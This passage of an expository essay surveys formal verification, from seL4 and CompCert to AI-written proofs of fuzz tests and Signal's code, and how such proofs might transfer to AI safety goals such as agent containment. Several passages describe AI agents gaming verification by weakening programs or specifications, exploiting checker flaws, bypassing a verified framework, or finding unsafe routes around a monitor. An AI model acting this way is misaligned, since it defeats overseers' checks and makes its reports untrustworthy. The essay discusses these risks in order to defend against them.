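# Transferring formal verification methods from other domains to AI safety

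## What does a formal proof about a system establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification in every case the specification covers. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s and developed it mainly for systems whose failure is expensive or deadly, such as operating systems, compilers, cryptography, chips, aircraft and industrial controllers. People who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, now want to use the same methods. How much these methods can help them depends on exactly what a proof covers.

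A formal proof about a system starts from two descriptions written in a language exact enough for a machine to process, called a formal language. The *specification* states what the system must or must not do. The *system model* describes the program, chip, network or machine mathematically. A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from the system model to the specification, and a *proof checker* is a program that rejects the chain if any step breaks the rules of logic. The proof directly covers only the system model, so anyone who applies the result to the real system also relies on the specification matching what people wanted, the system model matching the real system, the checker being correct, and the proof's assumptions about hardware being true. These make up the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean.

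### Proofs and tests

A test runs the system on one input and compares the result with what the tester expected. *seL4* (2010), the journal account of a verified operating-system kernel, gives an example of how little such tests can establish. A one-line program takes two whole numbers, x and y. If x is less than y, it computes x/y; otherwise it computes y/x. Testing it with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16 runs both branches, so the tests score 100% on the usual measure, the share of the code that they run. Yet the program divides by zero when x = 0, y = −1 and when x = −1, y = 0.

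Any careful tester would try zero here, but in a program of ten thousand lines nobody can be sure of having tried everything. Testing every input is impractical because two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of values, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

To prove that the program never divides by zero, we have to show that x < y implies y ≠ 0 in one branch and that x ≥ y implies x ≠ 0 in the other. Neither implication holds, so the proof gets stuck at exactly the two bugs. If we add a check that rejects zeros, both derivations become trivial, and the proof covers all 2⁶⁴ input pairs at once. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Donaldson's own career is a reason not to rely on that remark too heavily. After struggling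 for twelve years to make formal methods scale, Donaldson switched to random testing, which quickly found real bugs in software with millions of lines of code.

### A program that may send at most B bytes

Suppose a server holds something worth stealing, and its owner wants a program on it to send out at most B bytes in total. The program keeps a counter c, which starts at 0. When another part of the system passes it a message of n bytes, the program checks whether c + n ≤ B. If so, it sends the message and adds n to c; otherwise, it drops the message.

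The specification is that s, the number of bytes actually sent, never exceeds B. We can't check every run because there are infinitely many possible sequences of messages. The standard approach is to use an *invariant*, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. By induction, it remains true after every step.

The obvious candidate, "s ≤ B", turns out to be slightly too weak. The program consults its counter, and "s ≤ B" alone does not exclude a state in which B bytes have already gone out while the counter still reads 0. From there the next message would break the limit. The program never reaches such a state, but the proof has to show that. The remedy is to prove a little more, namely that c = s and s ≤ B:

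- At the start nothing has gone out and the counter is 0, so c = s = 0 ≤ B.
- Suppose c = s and s ≤ B, and a message of n bytes passes the check. The new total is s + n and the new counter is c + n. These are equal because c = s, and the check has just established that c + n ≤ B.
- If the message fails the check, neither number changes.

This completes the proof, which covers every sequence of messages of any length, including one that an attacker writes with full knowledge of the code. It is this general because no step depends on where n came from. The seL4 proofs likewise hold whatever user programs do to the memory they can reach.

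The server can still leak far more than B bytes. One reason is that the proof used ordinary whole numbers, while most programs use fixed-size integers. De Moura and Bjørner (2011) point out in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that in signed 32-bit arithmetic, 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ gives −2³¹, because the largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1. If B is 2³⁰ and the counter c has reached B, a further message of 2³⁰ bytes makes the sum negative, so the check passes and the server sends another gigabyte. Writing the check as n ≤ B − c fixes this, because the subtraction cannot overflow while c lies between 0 and B, which the invariant guarantees.

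An omission from the system model is harder to notice than a mistake in it. Suppose the server has a second network card, but the model has only one outgoing channel, and s counts the bytes on that channel. The theorem stays true whatever leaves through the second card, and a proof checker can't detect the omission because it has only the model to work on. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists a similar assumption, that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Many devices can write to memory on their own, and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel that the proof is about, so the drivers for such devices also need verification.

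Restarting the machine resets the counter to 0 but doesn't undo the leak, so the starting condition c = s is false. The specification may also be poor. A one-megabyte limit doesn't protect a cryptographic key, which can be 32 bytes long, and a program can leak information without sending any extra bytes by varying the pauses between messages. The seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't rule out such timing leaks, because it covers only the places inside the kernel where data could be stored.

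### Four families of method

The induction above fits on an index card. Real systems need tools, and the tools differ mainly in who or what finds the argument.

In *model checking*, a program searches every state the system can reach. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), describes this as a way to avoid writing proofs, which were tedious to construct by hand and did not scale to large programs. The user supplies a finite graph of states and a property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "the two processes are never in their critical sections together". The checker either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, an execution that ends in the violation, and some engineers use the method only to find counterexamples. With B = 1,000, the byte counter has 1,001 possible values and the search is instant, but ten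 such counters side by side have about 10³⁰ joint states. Much of the research since then has addressed this problem, called *state explosion*. Model checking matured in the design of computer hardware and communication protocols.

An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a formula and looks for values that make it true. To prove a statement, an engineer gives the solver the statement's negation. For the byte limit, the solver looks for values where c ≤ B and the check passes but the new total exceeds B. No such values exist over whole numbers, so the step is sound there, but over 32-bit numbers the solver returns a case like the one above. De Moura and Bjørner explain that the solver alternates between two procedures. Suppose the formula is "a is not at least 3, and a is either at least 3 or at least 5". One procedure leaves out the arithmetic and treats "at least 3"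 and "at least 5" as true-or-false variables. It sets "at least 3" to false and "at least 5" to true. The other procedure finds that no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and adds a rule against that combination. No other combination satisfies the formula, so it has no solution.

SMT solvers matured in software analysis, where Microsoft used one to automatically find overflow bugs in its own code. They can be unpredictable. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable can make a proof that used to succeed time out.

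With a *proof assistant* such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person writes the argument in a formal language, or directs its writing, and the software checks each step. The property can be as complex as the user likes, and the number of states can be infinite. These proofs take a lot of labour, though less now that AI systems do much of the writing. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a compiler researcher, traces proof assistants back to Automath in 1967 and describes two landmarks from mathematics: the four-colour theorem, finished in 2005 with about 60,000 lines of Rocq, and the Feit–Thompson theorem, which took six years and about 150,000 lines. Proof assistants matured through their use in mathematics and in the verification of kernels and compilers.

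*Abstract interpretation* runs a program on approximate values instead of exact ones. An analyser might record only that c lies between 0 and B, then compute how each instruction changes that range. The analysis is automatic, and if it finds no error of the type it checks for, the program has none. However, the approximation can produce false alarms. In the byte limiter, an analyser that keeps a separate range for each variable loses the fact that c = s. Because the code checks c but doesn't limit s directly, the analyser warns that s may grow without bound, although the program is correct. An analyser that also tracks differences between variables would find s − c = 0 and give no warning. The method matured in aviation, where engineers wanted assurance that flight-control software could not produce a specific class of errors in flight (division by zero, overflow, access outside an array).

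### What seL4 and CompCert proved, and at what cost

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so any bug in it can undermine everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the bare minimum. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first proof of *functional correctness* for a complete general-purpose kernel, showing that its C code does only what its specification allows.

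Klein and colleagues worked through three layers. At the top, an abstract specification states what each operation does but leaves some choices open, such as which of the ready tasks the kernel runs next. The executable specification below it fixes that choice, by priority and in rotation. The C code at the bottom does the same thing fast. For each neighbouring pair, they proved *refinement*, which means that whenever the lower layer takes a step, the upper layer permits a matching step, and a fixed relation between the states of the two layers still holds afterwards. Like c = s for the byte counter, this relation ties what the program stores to the quantities used to state the requirement. Proving that it holds took more than 150 invariants, which accounted for about 80% of the effort in the upper of the two refinements.

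The kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and cost about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, converts this into 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. (The figure of 25 person-years, which also circulates, includes designing and writing the kernel, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. The group also notes that the proof left out about 1,200 lines of start-up code, so that it covered some 7,500 lines.)

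Changing the system after it has been verified takes more proof work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already found 16 defects in seL4's C code. The verification found another 144, many of them typing errors and some serious enough to crash the kernel. If the proof's assumptions hold, no user program can crash seL4, send it into an endless loop or deceive it with a malformed request. Klein and colleagues acknowledged that a cynic might say the code now has exactly the same bugs as its specification, and they agreed that no proof can show that the specification is what users want. They replied that the specification is a third of the length of the code and much easier to reason about.

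The trusted base has shrunk since then. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes later proofs that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also describes a tool that proves the compiled machine code equivalent to the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler anymore. The proofs now exceed a million lines. They still apply only to a single processor core and depend on the hardware behaving as its manual describes.

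In 2009, relying on the compiler to be correct was a serious assumption. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can turn a proved program into a wrong executable without any warning. CompCert, Xavier Leroy's compiler for a large part of C, removes most of that risk in a different way from seL4. A single proof about the compiler itself covers every program it translates. The theorem is that if the source program never does anything the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the machine code behaves as the source prescribes. Donaldson counted 42,000 lines in the development, including about 6,000 for the compiler and 32,000 for the proof. The work took roughly three person-years.

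The theorem allows CompCert to report an error instead of compiling a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. Similarly, a byte limiter that drops every message never exceeds B. Clarke and colleagues distinguish safety properties ("nothing bad happens") from liveness properties ("something good happens"). Proving that a system meets a specification made up only of safety properties doesn't establish that the system is useful.

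CompCert uses a technique that matters well beyond compilers. Deciding which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers is hard, and the algorithm that does it well is awkward to prove correct. CompCert runs the algorithm without a proof, then passes the answer to a small checker that has been proved correct, and stops if the check fails. The connection between proved and unproved code still needs care. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists places where an error could still lead to wrong code, including some of the techniques for calling outside algorithms and the mathematical descriptions of C and of the processor.

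### The safety goals

People want to apply these methods to AI for several distinct purposes:

- Limiting the actions of AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses what to do next, such as running a command or sending an email. A specification might forbid an agent to delete backups or to send customer records outside the company.
- Securing the infrastructure that AI runs on, meaning the software and chips that store and execute a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Theft of the weights is one danger; leaks between customers who share a chip are another. Donaldson's current project, Keystone, aims at verified software for serving language models.
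- Bounding the behaviour of the model itself, by proving that a neural network's output stays within set limits for every input in some range.
- Bounding the physical effects of machines under AI control, for example by proving that a vehicle never leaves a safe region. Here the system model is not enough. The proof also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

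## How much has AI lowered the cost of proofs?

For most of its history, formal verification cost too much for nearly all software. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. Most companies lose less money to bugs than they would spend on preventing them with proofs, partly because their users bear much of the damage. In 2026, AI systems wrote almost all of the proof text in several large projects, which removed much of the labour of writing proofs. People still have to decide what to prove, and AI has not reduced that work as much.

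### Why language models suit proof writing

When a language model writes a proof, a proof checker finds the errors, whereas in most kinds of work a person has to find them. The checker applies the same rules no matter who or what wrote the proof, so a proof that passes after a thousand failed attempts is as good as any other. Kleppmann concludes that hallucinations hardly matter here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

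In 2025 an engineer at Galois, a formal methods company, directed Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to translate an old paper about concurrent programs into Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how the agent would draft a proof, run the checker, read the error messages, correct the draft and repeat the process. After several rounds the proof was often right. The agent wrote 2,535 lines of Lean but got only about halfway through the plan.

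Even so, the engineer thought the work would have gone faster by hand. The errors that slowed the work most were rare conceptual mistakes. The agent would get a concept wrong, write the mistake into the comments, and then rely on those comments in later rounds. Lean did not catch these mistakes, because a definition can be wrong without breaking any rule of logic.

So it is only partly true that nobody has to trust the prover. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement, or the program it describes, is still the one people had in mind. An agent allowed to edit either of them can pass the check by making the task easier, for example by replacing the program with one that does nothing.

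There is also a new risk that an agent searching hard for any proof the checker will accept will instead find a flaw in the checker. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people now consider this possibility whenever a new Lean proof appears, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs. Errors can also occur in the software around the checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how feeding random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a common compression library, exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program depended on.

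### From a failed attempt to a finished proof

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small library that lets a program read a block of data in pieces. The library stores the size of the block in bytes, *cap*, and the number of bytes the program has read, *pos*. When the program requests *len* bytes, the library returns nothing if *pos* ≥ *cap*. Otherwise it reduces *len* to *cap* if *len* is larger, copies *len* bytes starting at position *pos*, and adds *len* to *pos*.

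The specification is that the library never reads outside the block, however often the program calls it. An agent could proceed as follows:

1. The agent tries the invariant pos ≤ cap. This is true at the start, when pos = 0. To show that every read preserves it, the agent has to prove that pos + min(len, cap) ≤ cap whenever pos < cap.
2. The attempt fails, and the proof assistant displays the statement that remains to be proved along with the facts available. The agent now has to work out whether the statement is false or the proof is missing something. It tries cap = 64, pos = 40 and len = 40, which gives 80 ≤ 64. The library has a bug: a second read of 40 bytes runs 16 bytes past the end of the block.
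3. The agent repairs the code so that it reduces len to cap − pos. The new goal is pos + min(len, cap − pos) ≤ cap, which is simple arithmetic.
4. The checker still rejects the proof. The arithmetic shows that the read stays below cap, but nothing connects cap to the computer's memory, and the block might be shorter than cap bytes. This time the code is right and the proof lacks a *lemma*, a helper statement with its own proof. The lemma is that the block always contains at least cap readable bytes. Opening the block makes this true, and reading changes neither the block nor cap.
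5. With the lemma in place, the checker accepts the proof. The agent then reruns any other proofs that depend on the code it changed.

Human experts work in the same way, but an agent needs only minutes for a round, and many agents can work at once.

Some engineers stop at step 2 because they only want to find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked a Claude model to formalise one of the company's software kits in Lean and another formal language, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

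### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

A proof needs a specification, and most open-source libraries don't have one. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup, published a way around this problem that uses *fuzz tests*. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library, for example to an image library to open as a picture. Another program, the fuzzer, generates huge numbers of strings and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already does this for many open-source libraries. Fuzzing can show that some string causes a crash, and Anthropic and Theorem wanted Claude to prove that no string does.

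Lim and colleagues describe a pipeline that turns a fuzz test into a theorem. It first compiles the library and the test into one executable for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The compiler adds checks so that memory errors, such as a read outside an array, stop the program instead of going unnoticed. The claim that the program never crashes therefore covers memory errors too.

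The pipeline then combines the executable with two mathematical descriptions, one of the RISC-V processor and one of how Linux runs a program. From these it automatically generates the theorem that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code), for every input smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout and every response the modelled operating system can give. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.

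Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. For example, a test may compress its input, decompress the result, and stop with an error if the output differs from the input. Proving that this test never fails also proves that decompressing the compressed data returns the original.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 libraries, which have 239 fuzz tests between them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for an executable of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of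 megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, the pipeline generated a new theorem for the patched executable, and Claude proved that theorem instead. Claude could have cheated by deleting whatever code was hard to verify, so Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch.

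### What the fuzz-test proofs leave out

The 64 MB limit is the least serious restriction, because it is a setting that Anthropic and Theorem could raise before rerunning the proofs. The descriptions of the processor and of Linux are more restrictive, because they cover only programs that run a single thread and contain all their library code in one file. OpenNET lists multithreading, libraries loaded at runtime, and hardware faults among the risks the proofs don't cover. Anthropic also acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not on RISC-V.

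*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof from the security company Zellic and its partner V12. The proof follows a complete Linux program on x86 from launch to exit, including the start-up code of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. That start-up code is a large part of the difficulty. Its routine for comparing two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the processor that Leip's team chose, while the equivalent routine in the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V. The theorem assumes that exact processor model and allows the program to crash before its main part begins. The project started in mid-September 2026, about six weeks before the announcement.

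The fuzz tests leave the largest gap. In the example by Lim and colleagues, the fuzz test opens a block of data, reads from it once and closes it. On a first read pos is 0, so cap equals cap − pos and the bug has no effect. The theorem that this test never crashes is therefore true for every input, but a program that uses the library normally, reading until the data runs out, can still read past the end of the block.

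Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries in the project. On average, the fuzz tests called 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For Varnish, which stores copies of web pages to speed up websites, the figure was 0.7%. These percentages overstate how thoroughly the functions were tested, since a function counts as covered even if the test calls it only once, in one particular way.

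Lim and colleagues wrote replacement tests with the help of AI agents. Each test reads its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close", and skips any call that the library's rules forbid. A proof about such a test would cover every program that uses those functions correctly. The replacements reach 89.3% of the functions on average, and running them as ordinary fuzz tests has already exposed new bugs.

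These tests are harder to prove, however, because they cover call sequences of any length. A prover can follow a fixed sequence from start to finish, but for sequences of any length it needs an invariant for everything the library keeps in memory between calls. Lim and colleagues have published the tests as open challenges for AI provers. They left out two large cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a test for all of them would be too long for people to review properly.

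### Verifying Signal's encryption

In November 2026 Google DeepMind applied AI provers to a more ambitious kind of property, the security of code that implements an encryption protocol. The messaging app Signal has a protocol that prescribes how two phones exchange keys and messages, but even a sound protocol doesn't protect anyone if the code skips one of its steps. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, Signal's own library, libsignal.

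The phones begin with a handshake, called PQXDH, in which they agree on a shared secret. A mechanism called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. The proofs cover four properties:

- *Handshake secrecy*: an eavesdropper can't learn the shared secret.
- *Authentication*: an attacker can't pass off a message as coming from someone else.
- *Forward secrecy*: someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
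- *Post-compromise security*: after a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged new keys.

The proof has two parts. One connects the machine code to a mathematical description of the protocol, and the other shows that the protocol has the security properties. The machine code is for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM architecture used in most phones. Because the proof starts from machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

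Chaudhuri and colleagues proved the security properties using two established styles of proof. A *symbolic* proof assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key, and shows that an attacker who controls the network can't defeat the protocol. A *computational* proof allows for imperfect encryption, and shows that an attacker with limited computing power could defeat the protocol only by breaking one of its cryptographic building blocks, which the proof assumes to be secure. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer.

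DeepMind kept the writing of specifications separate from the proving. One agent wrote specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved specification, so a prover agent could gain nothing by changing the question. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (The company's announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, says only "over three million".)

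These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but about three times the length of seL4's C code.

The proofs cover a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. They don't cover the whole library, and they exclude key generation. If a phone produced predictable keys, an attacker could read its messages without contradicting any of the theorems. The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

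### How much cheaper proofs have become

The Signal work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes. That figure isn't directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, because it measures elapsed time, not labour, and it excludes the cost of computing. The proofs also differ in scope, since seL4's covers everything that a kernel's C code does, while Signal's covers selected security properties of one program.

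Counting lines of proof doesn't help much either. The fuzz-test project works out to about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, compared with 23 per line of C for seL4. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the newer proofs are much longer for the same amount of code, even though they establish less about it. Length was a rough measure of cost when people wrote every line, but they no longer do.

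In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes working alone for five weeks of evenings and weekends, directing AI agents on consumer subscriptions. Starting with only Lean's public mathematics library, the agents produced a verified compiler, a small program that switches between tasks, and a processor design that went to a chip manufacturer. No human reviewed any of the proofs. An early version of CompCert took about three person-years, but Hickey's compiler is much simpler because it translates a small purpose-built language, while CompCert handles most of C. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others could repeat the result.

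Over two weeks in July, the checks built into Hickey's project caught 255 errors, including claims that went beyond the evidence, outdated citations and badly formed theorem statements. No incorrect proof got into the record during that time. The agents' mistakes that needed attention were in the parts of the project that Lean couldn't check.

These figures show a large fall in the human labour needed to write a proof once someone has stated the theorem, but they don't support a single estimate of its size.

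### Two sets of predictions

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering in the foreseeable future. He argued that proofs were becoming cheaper and that AI-generated code was creating a need for them, because people would rather have a proof than review all that code themselves. At the time, a human specialist still had to guide the work.

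Eleven months later, Keles judged that the prediction had already come true, citing the growing number of verification startups and the interest among leading developers of AI coding tools. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) points to a large rise in Google searches on the subject over two years. This is good evidence of interest, but weaker evidence that ordinary software teams now routinely prove things about their code.

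Kleppmann also expected the main obstacle to soon be cultural, with engineers slow to notice that the methods had become practical, but they seem to have noticed quickly. Lim and colleagues, like Tolmach and Klaus, now think the main obstacle is deciding what to prove, which Kleppmann had named as the next challenge.

Keles argues that easier proofs also make it harder to know whether a theorem was worth proving. When a proof took years, readers could reasonably assume it was, because researchers had staked their reputations on the theorem and others had reviewed it and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is too much for people to scrutinise in that way. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the specific properties they have verified.

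In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made more specific predictions about what AI-driven verification would achieve by the end of 2027. They concern compilers, memory errors in Linux, and an entire chip. With about a year to go, there has been some progress on each:

- **Compilers.** Hickey's agents verified a small one in weeks. The compilers that most of the industry uses are vastly larger. Proofs about machine code, like those for Signal, also make a verified compiler less necessary, because they cover whatever the compiler produced.
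- **Memory errors in Linux.** OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. This is one self-contained component. The kernel as a whole runs many threads at once and deals constantly with hardware devices, so verifying it requires a much richer system model than the one behind the fuzz-test proofs.
- **An entire chip.** Hickey's first submitted design had 902 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit. Of these, 288 (31.9%) came from designs checked in Lean, and AI agents wrote the rest in an ordinary hardware language. The chip is also a modest one.

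Irving cautioned that if the same AI system writes both the program and the specification, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed. The Galois engineer ran into a small version of this problem in 2025.

Testing can catch some of these errors. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of how standard Python behaves. To check the interpreter against Python itself, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

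## When can a verification method be moved to a safety goal?

Proofs that are easy to produce help AI safety only if they rule out something harmful. Many people hope to achieve this by *transfer*, which means applying a verification method developed for one kind of system to a safety goal it was not designed for. For example, the methods behind seL4 could be used to stop thieves from copying a model's weights.

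A verification method can be moved to a safety goal only if people can write the harm as a specification and model the system accurately. The proof must also scale to the real system, its assumptions must hold against an intelligent adversary, and the AI must be unable to cause the harm without going through the proved component. If the proof doesn't scale, there is no theorem, and if any other condition fails, the harm can still happen even when the theorem is true.

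### Writing the harm as a specification

Some harms are easy to specify. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a machine that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. The specification only has to mention events inside the machine: no session starts unless the machine has checked a valid credential. (A thief with a stolen password still gets in, because the password is valid.)

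A safety goal might require that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. We could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then we would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

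One workaround is to specify something measurable that usually accompanies harm, such as user complaints. However, a capable system may meet that specification without avoiding the harm, for example by talking users out of complaining. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Even when a harm can be stated exactly, someone has to write the statement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on language models. On one benchmark, models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept their meaning. Most of the others would pass a syntax check, so the user would get no warning that the proof will be about the wrong requirement. Other tasks may give very different figures.

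### Modelling the system accurately

Anthropic and Theorem could generate their theorems about fuzz tests automatically because a compiled program is precisely defined and the processor's manual describes what each instruction does.

A specification about consequences also needs a world model. Suppose an AI system designs drugs, and the specification forbids molecules that poison people. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Researchers have to learn those facts from experiments, so a proof about toxicity is only as reliable as what they have learned.

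### Keeping the proof manageable

Large proofs are feasible when a system divides into parts. In *compositional verification*, a prover shows that each function in a program meets its own specification, then uses those specifications, without going back to the code, to prove something about the whole program. With AI writing them, proofs about whole executables are now feasible.

Neural networks have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them do, so the networks don't divide into separate parts that can each be proved to meet a specification. For language models, nobody has a specification for the whole network either.

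### A car that brakes for obstacles

All three of these conditions are hard to meet for a car's automatic emergency brake. Suppose a camera films the road, a neural network detects obstacles, and a controller applies the brakes. The specification is that the car always stays at least 5 metres from anything in front of it.

The first difficulty is modelling the environment. If the world model lets other road users do anything physically possible, someone can always jump out too late for any car to stop, so no controller satisfies the specification. If the model allows only typical behaviour, the proof doesn't cover the unusual behaviour that causes many accidents. Engineers can assign probabilities to behaviours, but they have to estimate those probabilities and include the uncertainty in the guarantee. The world model must also describe what the camera misses.

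Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so engineers can't fully specify correct object detection. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes still specify the safety of the whole vehicle. They can then work backwards to what the network must do. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle comes into view 50 metres ahead, and 5 metres are kept as a margin, the car can travel 50 − 25 − 5 = 20 metres before it must brake. The network therefore has one second to detect the obstacle, and it doesn't matter whether it classifies it as a person or a post.

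Proving that the network always meets this deadline is much harder. A colour camera with 1,000 × 600 pixels can produce 256^1,800,000 different images, a number with more than four million digits. Nearly all of them are noise that the camera would never record on a road, but to exclude the noise we would need a formal description of what roads look like. If the network also keeps learning after the car is sold, the proof soon applies only to an outdated version of it.

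### Assumptions that hold against an adversary

An assumption that holds in ordinary use can fail once somebody has a reason to break it. A kernel proof typically assumes that memory keeps whatever a program stores there. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this research when they note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

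Assumptions about probability are at least as fragile. If two detectors each miss one dangerous input in a thousand and fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. But an attacker will look for inputs that fool both, and then the failures are no longer independent.

The safest approach is to assume as little as possible about the adversary. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. An agent acts through a *framework*, ordinary software that carries out the actions the model chooses. The proof treats the AI as a procedure with unspecified contents that may return any action the framework accepts, and the framework must enforce its policy for every possible sequence of actions. The result therefore holds whether the model is reliable, confused, controlled by an attacker or trying to cause harm. The byte limiter's proof covered hostile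 messages for the same reason.

### Closing the ways around the proved component

Moon and Varshney's guarantee depends on *effect exclusivity*, which means that everything the agent does to the outside world must pass through the verified framework. For example, if the framework holds the password to a company's database and the agent can reach the database only by sending requests to the framework, then the proved component controls all of the agent's access to the data. If the agent can also run commands on a machine where the password is stored in a file, it could read the password and bypass the framework. The theorem would still be true, but it would no longer guarantee that the database is protected. Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, but the sandboxes in common use have not been formally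 verified.

In a study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carried out transactions for users. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to the same goal. This is only one study, but it is a good reason to measure whole tasks as well as individual actions.

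### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most demanding transfer anyone has proposed is *Guaranteed Safe AI*, the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. They want quantitative guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, including for systems more intelligent than people. The framework has three components:

- A **world model** covers every future effect of the AI's actions that matters to the specification. Where it is uncertain, it should err on the side of including too many possibilities.
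- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides collectively how much risk to allow.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system that operates the gates of a dam proposes opening one gate halfway. The world model gives the range of river levels that could follow, allowing for uncertain rainfall. The specification requires the chance of flooding the town downstream to stay below an agreed figure. If the verifier can prove that the proposal meets this requirement, the gate opens. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over. Nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at its proposal, because the guarantee doesn't depend on that.

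Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

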